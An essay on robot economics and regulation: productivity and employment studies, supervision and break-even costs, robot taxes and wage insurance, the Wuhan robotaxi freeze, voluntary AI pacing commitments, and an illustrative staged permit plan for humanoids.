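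Later studies found smaller gains. *Robots at work* (Almeida and Sequeira, 2023) extended the earlier analysis to 25 countries and to 2017. It found that the effect on productivity growth fell by at least half after 2008, and that more of the remaining effect came from reducing hours worked than from increasing output. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) combined 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had given productivity "at best, a small boost". Studies with large positive results were more likely to be published, so the published results overstated the gains. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, whose members would prefer a finding of larger gains.

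One explanation is that companies automated the easiest jobs first. Economists call a machine "so-so" if it replaces a worker but barely lowers the cost of the job. The gains may also have gone to only a few companies. Schneider cites research by Stiebale and colleagues in which robots raised productivity and profits at firms that were already ahead, while other firms in the industry gained nothing or lost.

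### What they did to jobs and wages

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labour markets across the United States instead of comparing countries. They measured how many people in each market had worked in the industries that later adopted robots fastest in Europe. They used European adoption because a boom or slump in an American town could not have caused it.

Between 1993 and 2007, American companies added about one robot per thousand workers. In areas with that increase, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to areas with none. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and on building sites that depended on factory workers' spending. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. After allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national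 loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all, and a 0.42% fall in wages, according to Brown, in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*. The national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between regions.

Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 areas from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced employment in the earlier years but increased it in the later ones. ITIF, an American technology think tank, reported their estimate for the later years in a commentary titled *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023).

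That number is hard to believe as a general rule. Car factories took 81% of the new robots in America between 2004 and 2016, according to Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*. The American car industry nearly collapsed in 2009 and then recovered, so towns with car plants would have gained jobs in those years even without new robots. The change of direction is more credible than its size, because Altindag and colleagues also found early losses followed by gains, and no overall fall in employment in exposed areas.

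Studies of wages miss a benefit that is the main finding of one study: each extra robot per thousand workers reduced applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 people of working age, mostly among those aged 55 to 64. The study values the avoided claims at about $17,000 per robot per year. That figure is an estimate of future payments avoided and comes mainly from car plants, so it is not a sound basis for estimating the savings from a humanoid in a shop. But the finding fits other research the study cites, which found fewer work injuries in the United States, Germany and Italy after companies installed robots. In Norway, however, sick leave rose.

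In Germany, new jobs in business services made up for the factory jobs that robots destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that a stable total can hide a loss for young people, who can no longer enter the affected occupation and must start in sectors with different wages. In France, firms that bought robots grew, but employment in their industries fell because they took business from competitors. Job growth among a robot maker's customers is therefore weak evidence that robots increase employment overall.

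*Robots vs. workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 33 studies and found that robots had hardly any overall effect on employment or wages, but clear losses in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled jobs. *Robots and wages* (2025), which used 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, also found almost no effect on wages. It found that research on the United States tends to favour negative results, so the American losses may be somewhat smaller than they appear. Even when the average effect is near zero, robots can still harm individual workers, such as a 55-year-old welder whose town has only one factory.

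### Who is exposed next, and what the forecasters expect

Robots that can cope with unfamiliar surroundings could affect different people. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground, and had a language model score how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. They used these scores to rank 774 American occupations by exposure to robotics. Pile-driver operators came first, closely followed by sewing machine operators, loggers and lorry drivers. University language teachers came last.

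Exposure to robots is highest in jobs with low pay and low educational requirements, the reverse of the pattern for chatbots. The ranking is an upper bound on where robots could matter, since it ignores cost, regulation and whether the robots work yet. It also doesn't distinguish between a robot that replaces a logger and one that makes him more productive. Airline pilots are in the top 20, which shows that a job can be highly exposed without any plan to remove the people who do it.

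Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to reach $15 billion by 2030 (Chan, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, expects the country's self-driving industry to be worth 83.1 billion yuan by the same year, The Straits Times reports. Both firms serve investors, and their forecasts measure sales, which are a cost to the buyer. A budget of $15 billion would buy about 1.1 million humanoids at the price of Unitree's G1, but only about 115,000 at the price of the Figure 03. Cheaper robots could do more good while shrinking the market, so a legislator should not count such a forecast as the benefit that a rule puts at risk.

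### The price of supervision

The supervision cost per hour of robot work is the supervisor's hourly cost divided by the number of robots she supervises. The table assumes $30 an hour, including the employer's taxes and benefits.

| Robots per supervisor | Cost per robot-hour | Where the ratio comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | Teleoperation |
| 3 | $10.00 | China's 2023 rule for driverless taxis |
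| 43 | $0.70 | Waymo's assistants and fleet in 2026 |
| 62 | $0.48 | 16 supervisors for 1,000 robots |
| 83 | $0.36 | 12 supervisors for 1,000 robots |

Most of the saving comes from the first few robots added per supervisor. Going from one robot per supervisor to three saves $20 per robot-hour, and going from three to 43 saves another $9.30, which leaves little more to save. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots, increasing the number of supervisors from 12 to 16 was enough to answer 99% of requests within ten seconds, and the four extra people add 12 cents to the cost of each robot-hour. If a company says that a rule requiring this response time would ruin it, it either has very thin margins or needs far more human help than it admits.

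A rule that requires one supervisor for every three robots is much more expensive, and a regulator should have evidence that it prevents serious harm. Desks, training and night shifts would raise all these figures, but even if they doubled the cost, supervision at Waymo's ratio would come to only $1.40 an hour.

### When a humanoid costs less than a worker

A robot's purchase price is often less than half of its total cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two thirds of the cost of industrial robots goes to local firms that install, program and maintain them. If the same holds for a humanoid bought for $30,000, it would cost $90,000 over its life, or $10 an hour over three years of 3,000 working hours each. Insurance, electricity and software fees might add $5, for a total of $15 an hour. A cheaper robot that needs almost no installation might cost $6 an hour in all. In this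 example, the worker and the supervisor each cost their employer $30 an hour.

Speed matters as much as price, because a robot that works half as fast needs two hours to do an hour's work. The costs are equal when

Robots per supervisor = supervisor's hourly cost ÷ (worker's hourly cost × robot's relative speed − robot's other hourly costs)

| Robot's speed compared with the worker | Break-even ratio, $15 robot | Break-even ratio, $6 robot |
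|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 1.3 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 1.8 |
| Half | Never | 3.3 |
| One third | Never | 7.5 |
| One fifth | Never | Never |

The robot is cheaper above the ratio in the table. "Never" means it would cost too much even with no supervisor. Today's robots mostly belong in the lower rows because they handle objects three to ten times more slowly than people. For most handling jobs, this slowness limits profit more than supervision rules do.

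A robot teleoperated by someone paid $30 an hour can't compete with a local worker at the same wage, because the company pays for both the operator and the robot. It can compete if the operator works in a country where labor costs $8 an hour. If the robot costs $15 an hour, the total is $23, which is cheaper than the local worker if the robot works at the same speed, but not if it works at three quarters of that speed. Using a robot this way mainly moves the job abroad.

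A saving for the employer isn't always a gain for the country. If each supervisor oversees three robots and they work as fast as people, a $15-an-hour robot does $30 worth of work for $25, including supervision. If the displaced worker finds an equally productive job, the economy is $5 an hour better off. If he finds none, the economy has spent $25 an hour on work he was available to do. It breaks even if displaced workers find equally productive work for 83% of their old hours. At 43 robots per supervisor, the robot costs $15.70 an hour with supervision, and the break-even point falls to 52%. The calculation ignores the value of free time, but it shows how a robot that is barely cheaper than a person can enrich its owner and leave everyone else poorer.

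### What delay costs when robots are safer

Slow approval can also cause deaths. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They modelled American road deaths under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, comparing a policy of allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the model, early release nearly always saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

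The result depends on the cars improving after release and on people using them widely. Suppose automated cars could take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year, and that they improve steadily from 10% to 80% safer than human drivers over five years. Releasing them now instead of waiting five years would save 2,250 lives if they took over all of that driving immediately, but 90 if they did only 4% of it during those years.

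The regulator must also know that the cars are safer, but nobody can measure a 10% difference in deaths before release. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that even showing a car is no deadlier than the average American driver takes about 275 million miles without a death. The earlier figure of 136 million miles for Waymo is based on a higher rate of fatal crashes among human drivers.

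The objection to RAND's argument is that an early disaster can halt adoption, a danger Kalra and Groves acknowledged. In the example, a disaster that delayed wide use by one year would lead to 800 more deaths, because the cars would by then be 80% safer. If early release saves 90 lives, it is worth the risk only if it raises the chance of such a disaster by less than about 11 percentage points.

Backlash is a realistic assumption. The police recorded no injuries in the Wuhan stoppage, but a permit freeze followed. People familiar with the decision told Bloomberg that it barred all self-driving companies in China, including competitors whose cars had worked normally that night, from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities.

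For robotaxis with a long record, the case against delay is much stronger than it was in 2017. On Waymo's own figures, its cars have avoided about 55 crashes with a serious injury or death. The true number is smaller if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. Nobody has shown that home humanoids are safer than the people they would replace, so a manufacturer can't yet claim that delaying them causes deaths.

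### How large a robot tax should be

A tax on robots slows their adoption, which protects the wages of people who compete with them but also reduces output. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning use measured effects on the distribution of wages to work out how to balance the two. The best rate is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value under current American income taxes, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. Costinot and Werning also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

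Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reach a different schedule by comparing generations. A robot tax helps people who already do routine work, because they can't easily change occupation, while young people can still choose another career. The best tax is therefore positive until today's routine workers retire, about 40 years from now for a 25-year-old, and zero after that. In an earlier version of their model, where the government could use only a simple income tax, the rate went as high as 30%. The case for taxing robots is stronger in countries that have fewer effective ways to help low earners.

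The zero rate is based on the assumption that young people can choose jobs that robots won't take over. That assumption was reasonable when robots were arms that weld and paint. If advanced robots can also do varied physical work, a 20-year-old who avoids the assembly line and becomes a lorry driver may need the same protection later.

ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) argues that ageing countries badly need faster productivity growth and should do nothing to discourage investment in machines. Schneider's results weaken this argument, because a country loses little by discouraging investment in machines that bring little benefit. But the disability savings of $17,000 a year strengthen it, because they would far exceed the $1,110 due under a 3.7% tax on a $30,000 robot. The savings would even justify a subsidy if they held for new machines.

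That $1,110 adds 12 cents an hour when spread over 9,000 hours of work. A tax at this rate would rarely decide whether a company buys the robot, and it would raise little money for people who lose their jobs. It would also require a legal definition of a robot, which would give companies a reason to buy machines that fall just outside it.

### Wage insurance, retraining and ownership

When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference. If a driver who earned $25 an hour finds work at $17, a scheme that covers half the gap for two years pays him about $16,000. A robot that works 3,000 hours a year does the work of one and a half full-time employees, so the insurance costs $24,000 per robot, or $2.67 for each hour the robot works over its lifetime. In the example with three robots per supervisor, the employer saves $5 an hour, so it could pay for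 the insurance and still profit.

The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for about two decades for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared eligible workers with those just too young to qualify. Workers with the insurance went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the scheme roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance doesn't help people who find no new job, however, and if it covered jobs lost to robots, administrators would have to decide whether a robot or poor business was the reason for each loss.

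Retraining has a more mixed record. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train people for particular local industries and found substantial gains in earnings. But those programmes pick applicants who seem likely to succeed. A 58-year-old lorry driver has few working years left to earn back the cost of a long course, so wage insurance suits him better, while retraining suits his younger colleagues.

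Ownership goes further, because it gives people an income from robots whether or not they work. Perlo and colleagues warn that people without capital might have to rent robots from those who own them. A public fund could buy shares in robot companies and pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982. The dividend would be small for a long time. A million robots that each save $5 an hour would yield $15 billion a year, less than $60 for each American adult. The same money would give $10,000 to each of the 1.5 million workers whose hours the robots replaced. Until robots are far more common, helping people who lose their jobs will do more good than paying everyone a dividend.

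A public fund would also make the government a part-owner of companies it has to regulate, and officials might hesitate to order a recall that lowers the dividend. Worker ownership avoids this conflict. Taxi drivers, for example, could receive shares in the fleet that replaces them. But if the company fails, they lose their savings as well as their work, so they should be free to sell their shares.

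On balance, wage insurance funded by a levy on the hours robots work is the best place to start, because it reaches the workers who lose out and ends once they have adjusted. A small robot tax is defensible mainly to slow automation that is too fast for older workers to adjust to.

### The Wuhan protests of 2024

People who expect to lose from robots can also stop them. In 2024, residents of Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Late that year, regulators froze approvals for several months to calm the public, resuming them in early 2025, according to The Straits Times. A better fallback manoeuvre would not have prevented the freeze, which came more than a year before the cars stopped on the city's expressways.

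The protests worked even though the country's government badly wants to lead the industry and doesn't face competitive elections, so regulators elsewhere may give way sooner. Drivers are also unusually well placed to resist, because there are many of them, they know each other and they can block a street. Home cleaners may lose as much without anyone noticing, because they work alone.

A company can compare the cost of such a freeze with the cost of sharing the gain with drivers. If 1,000 robotaxis would each have earned $5 an hour for ten hours a day, a four-month delay costs their operator about $6 million, enough to pay 375 drivers $16,000 each. Some drivers want to keep driving and won't be satisfied with money. But an operator that makes the offer before its cars arrive gives drivers less reason to oppose them, and the city less reason to choose between drivers and robotaxis.

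## Moving step by step from today's use to wider use

Governments have to decide how fast robots may spread before anyone knows how often they will injure people or how many jobs they will replace. Governments can widen use as evidence accumulates, let developers build first and regulate after harm appears, or halt until someone proves that people can keep control. In 2026 most of the debate over these options has been about the most capable AI models, but it also applies to robots, which increasingly run on such models.

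### Three paths

Grab, a Singapore transport company, is testing delivery robots and self-driving vehicles in the city's Punggol district. Its chief technology officer told a summit in May that the company gets its robots working in simulation and in small numbers before adding hundreds, because "a long tail of issues" could emerge later (MLex, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defends a similar middle way for AI in general. He argues that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

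People who want to build first worry more about missed benefits and foreign rivals. President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also says it needs watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An executive of the Chinese humanoid maker Galbot told the Singapore summit that Beijing prioritizes large-scale deployment and commercial use, and supports them with test sites and long-term funding. There is a good argument for this approach where robots are already safer than people, because more people die if deployment is delayed. Building first works badly for harm that nobody can undo. Although an operator can reverse a faulty update within minutes, a government can't easily take a robot force away from a ruler who already commands it.

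Supporters of a halt start from that kind of harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If people lose control of such a system, they may not get a second chance. The bill is aimed at superintelligence, not ordinary robots. A halt on ordinary robots until they are proven safe would never end, because showing a low injury rate takes millions of hours of use. A halt makes more sense for robots that use force, where the first serious failure could be a coup.

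Widening use gradually is the best path for most other robots, provided somebody decides in advance what evidence would allow the next step and what evidence would require a step back. Without these thresholds, a gradual rollout differs from building first only in speed.

### When rules fall behind the robots

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI at a Shenzhen research institute, argues that the main danger is the growing gap between how fast robots are deployed and how fast governments respond. He divides this gap into three lags. Governments notice changes late because their statistics count robots and jobs but not the tasks that move from workers to robots. They act late because labour offices deal with whole jobs and competition authorities with single markets. They also help workers late, usually only after those workers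 have formally lost their jobs.

Liu considers a lag over only when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers funded help. Announcements and early consultations don't count. By that measure, China's lag on humanoid safety has not ended, because its mandatory standards are unlikely to be finished before mid-2028.

Liu's remedies are regular reports on where robots work and what they do, duties for each company in proportion to what it controls, thresholds that trigger a response, and funds that pay out automatically. In his warehouse example, a review starts if robot hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%, or if one platform controls more than half of the automated work in a region. He calls these numbers illustrative.

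The first threshold would miss some losses. Suppose a growing warehouse would have needed 20% more staff hours without robots. If it doubles its robot hours and cuts staff hours by 5%, it does not reach the threshold, although workers have lost about a fifth of the hours they would otherwise have had. A regulator could compare staff hours per parcel instead.

Liu calls the lag the biggest risk because it comes before the others, since a government can't reduce injuries, job losses or concentration that it can't see. He doesn't claim that the lag always does more harm than job losses, and he concedes that data on general-purpose robots are thin and that installation and certification may slow their spread. His argument is a good reason to set up reporting early, but it doesn't show that the lag is a bigger danger than, say, a rush to deploy robots that fall over. Governments can also act quickly,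 as Chinese regulators did when they froze permits within weeks of the Wuhan stoppage.

### What came of the voluntary commitments

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, and argued that competition keeps any company or country from doing so alone.

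On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, and an external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, they agreed with officials to have the team and the auditor by 31 December and to "aim" for a committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but the dates at least let outsiders ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

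Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before letting a new model help develop its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also brought in some embedded evaluators and has proposed tracking progress by how well its base models predict text.

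These steps slow the companies down, so they are more than public relations. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his own company has adopted. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees. He now says self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

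The accord does little for robots directly. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems they shouldn't, but not physical injuries caused by robots. Nvidia and OpenAI have supplied robot makers with chips or models, but no company whose main business is robots signed the accord. A humanoid manufacturer could still copy the arrangement now, with a named auditor and a published date.

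### How regulators have staged permission so far

California has for years issued permits for self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. To reach the next stage, a company applies and officials judge the application. The requirements are public, but the state has not published a crash rate that would automatically qualify a company for the next permit.

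In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the fire department. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet. In October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV made both restrictions and its reasons public.

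In 2025, the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have between 1.5 and 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the estimation method. The minimum would keep out companies with little testing experience, but meeting it wouldn't show that a car is safe.

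Britain's 2024 Act lets ministers permit pilot passenger services before its full authorisation scheme starts. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The procedure is public, but the Act sets no mileage or injury rate that a service must meet before it moves from tests to carrying passengers. Baidu's Apollo Go began road tests in London in July and plans to offer rides in 2027, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). The British authorities can refuse a passenger permit until Baidu explains why its cars stopped in Wuhan, which gives them leverage that the people there never had.

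Other places keep early robots in supervised test zones. Singapore uses Punggol, where Grab itself decides when a few robots have done well enough to add hundreds. It has published no threshold for that decision. Hong Kong had issued seven pilot licences for 63 vehicles by June (Lam, 2026, *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests*). A zone limits who can get hurt and makes it easy to send robots back, but robots that learn the streets of one district may do worse in the next.

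China's freeze was the most drastic step back. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis in April and told local governments to review their own operations. The agencies didn't announce the freeze or the conditions for ending it, so companies couldn't tell what they had to prove.

The restart was just as opaque. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), again relying on unnamed sources, reported that the review ended in late June and that some cities gradually began to issue permits again. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, which had just lowered its barriers to entry and begun to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis.

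In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers. In August, passengers could order rides in outer districts, away from the busiest streets. FintecDaily reported that one user completed a trip in the Jingkai district, while others in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. A smaller area with simpler roads is a sensible first step after a failure. But a city official had promised on 2 April to publish the findings, and by early September neither the city nor Baidu had done so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cars returned because someone had fixed the fault or because enough time had passed.

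### What has to come first

Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once it is in wide use. A practical answer is to start with the measures that nobody can add later and adjust the rest as data arrive.

| When | Measures | Why they can't wait |
|---|---|---|
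| Before the first robot starts work | An accountable company, insurance, an independent stop controller, an event recorder | Nobody can record an accident afterwards, and changing hardware in a sold robot is expensive |
| From the first day | Reports of hours, injuries and requests for help | Without early figures, nobody can tell whether a later fleet is better or worse |
| Before a service depends on robots | A second supplier, software escrow, step-in rights | A failing company can no longer pay for them |
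| Before the first police or military contract | Split command keys, a list of forbidden orders, permanent logs | Whoever holds sole command can block them |
| Before large job losses | Wage insurance and a levy to pay for it | Workers need the money at once |
| As evidence arrives | Fleet limits, supervision ratios, insurance premiums | These can wait, because they need measured rates |

### An illustrative plan for humanoids

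A regulator can connect the size of a fleet to its record with the rule of three. A robot-year is one robot working for a year, here 3,000 hours. If a robot design has a record without a serious injury, then with 95% confidence

Most injuries to expect next year = 3 × robots next year ÷ robot-years on record

A regulator willing to risk three serious injuries a year should therefore allow no more robots than the number of robot-years the design has run without a serious injury. Three is only an example, and how many injuries to risk is a political choice. All the numbers in the plan are illustrative and apply to one design whose robots share software.

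| | Fenced workplaces | Shared workplaces | Public places | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Pass the stop drill | 500 robot-years behind fences in which no robot left its zone or failed to stop | 1,000 robot-years in shared workplaces without a serious injury; clear a crossing without a connection | 2,000 robot-years in public places without a serious injury; pass impact tests with a child-sized dummy |
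| Maximum fleet | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Supervisors on duty | 6, or 1 for 83 robots | 9, or 1 for 56 | 27, or 1 for 37 | 100, or 1 for 20 |
| Insurance for one event | $5 million | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Condition for going back | One robot leaves its zone or ignores a stop: halt them all until the cause is fixed | Two serious injuries in a year: return behind fences | Two serious injuries in a year: return to workplaces | Three serious injuries in a year: stop sales, limit speed and loads |

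Fences keep people away from the robots, so the injury formula doesn't limit the size of the fenced fleet. The plan allows 500 robots because that many can finish the entry test for shared workplaces in a year. The test counts every escape or failed stop as an injury, because it could have injured someone if people had been nearby.

The supervisor numbers come from Erlang's formula for queues, with 99% of requests for help answered in time. The other inputs are assumptions, which an operator would replace with its own measurements. In workplaces, each robot needs two minutes of help every four hours, and it can wait five minutes for that help behind a fence but only one minute among people. In public places, each robot needs help every two hours and can wait only ten seconds. In homes, each robot needs help every four hours and can wait a minute, but each request takes ten minutes because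 every home is different.

The insurance covers injuries from a bad update. The amount is based on one robot in a hundred seriously injuring somebody before the operator halts the fleet, and on each victim needing $5 million. If the robots work behind a fence, the likely victim is a single technician. This cover could be expensive at first, because an insurer that priced in three injuries a year would charge $30,000 for each robot in a shared workplace, more than many humanoids cost. New manufacturers would need the shared insurance pool until they have a track record.

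The conditions for going back to an earlier step have to allow for some bad luck. A robot that meets the target of one serious injury per 10 million hours would still reach the limit by chance in about 1% of years in shared workplaces, 4% in public places and 2% in homes. The entry tests are harder to pass, since the same robot has only a 55% chance of completing 2,000 robot-years in public places without an injury. One injury should therefore lengthen the test to about 3,160 robot-years instead of ending it.

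With full fleets and no injuries, robots would be allowed in homes after five years. If there were still no injuries, the formula would allow 16,000 robots in homes in the fifth year after that. The plan is weakest where it uses a safety record from one setting to admit robots to another. Homes have hazards that public places lack, such as stairs with a toddler at the bottom, and they have no passers-by to press the stop button. The home stage therefore needs its own impact tests, and its count of robot-years should start again from zero.

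1X planned to deliver NEOs to homes by the end of 2026, so it would have good reason to object to a five-year wait. A light robot with a soft shell could instead qualify through laboratory tests. In the earlier example of an arm that might hit a child, 300 clean trials and a force limiter put the rate below one serious injury per 10 million hours. At that rate, even 10,000 robots would cause fewer than three such injuries a year. But the calculation covers only one hazard, so a regulator could let such robots start in 500 homes, with hot liquids and stairs forbidden, and count their hours there.

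### Which steps need a law

The two workplace stages can start without new law. Galbot's executive expects semi-structured industrial sites to be the first big market anyway, because conditions there are easier to control. A factory or hospital can write the stop drill, the supervision ratio and the insurance into its contract. Insurers can require records of hours of use before they quote a price, and manufacturers can publish those hours. A regulator can publish draft thresholds before it has the power to enforce them.

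Robots in public places and homes need a statute, because passers-by and visitors sign no contract. The statute would have to make insurance and reporting compulsory, limit fleets, and let the regulator return a design to the previous stage. It should require the regulator to publish its reasons and, when it finds a fault, to restrict only the designs that share it. China is moving towards a legal basis for robotaxis. A draft road traffic law, which legislators first considered on 25 August, would require a self-driving car to pass a test on traffic rules and be registered before it uses the road. The manufacturer or importer would answer for traffic offences while the system drives, unless it can prove that the system wasn't involved, according to FintecDaily.

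Countries need to agree on less than one might expect given the global supply chain. Liu proposes making certain obligations a condition of market access, so that a country can demand data from any company that sells there, wherever it builds its robots. To accept each other's robot-years, however, countries need to agree on what counts as a serious injury. Otherwise each would have to repeat the tests, which small countries would find very hard. The United States and China could also use the incident hotline they agreed to set up this autumn to warn each other about faults in robots that both countries use.

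Limits on robot forces need agreement most, because no army wants to be the only one whose robots must wait for human permission. On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi himself said AI should remain under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so neither country has a text to hold the other to.

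### How staged plans fail

Some pilots never end. If Hong Kong's 63 vehicles each ran 3,000 hours a year, they would take 159 years to collect the 30 million hours needed to show a low injury rate. Politicians may like such a small pilot anyway, because it looks modern and puts few people at risk. Each permit should therefore have an end date, by which the regulator must widen the pilot, close it, or explain in public what it still needs to learn.

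Thresholds also fail when nobody enforces them. In July 2024, several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan and blocked traffic, and in August a map fault interrupted the service. The fleet still grew after both events, and a much larger stoppage followed in 2026. Officials find it hard to shrink a popular service over a fault that hurt nobody. It helps if a permit to expand lapses unless the regulator confirms in writing that the robots still meet the permit's conditions. A slow regulator could then delay a safe company's expansion, so the operator should be able to keep its current fleet while it waits.

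The last common failure is a regulator without engineers. A city office that has to review a robotaxi service but can't read its logs will mostly repeat what the operator says. Ten engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million. Spread over the 4,000 robots the plan allows for one design across its four stages, that is $500 a robot, or 17 cents for each hour of work. The regulator should receive the fee whether it approves or refuses a permit, so that its engineers have no financial reason to approve it.
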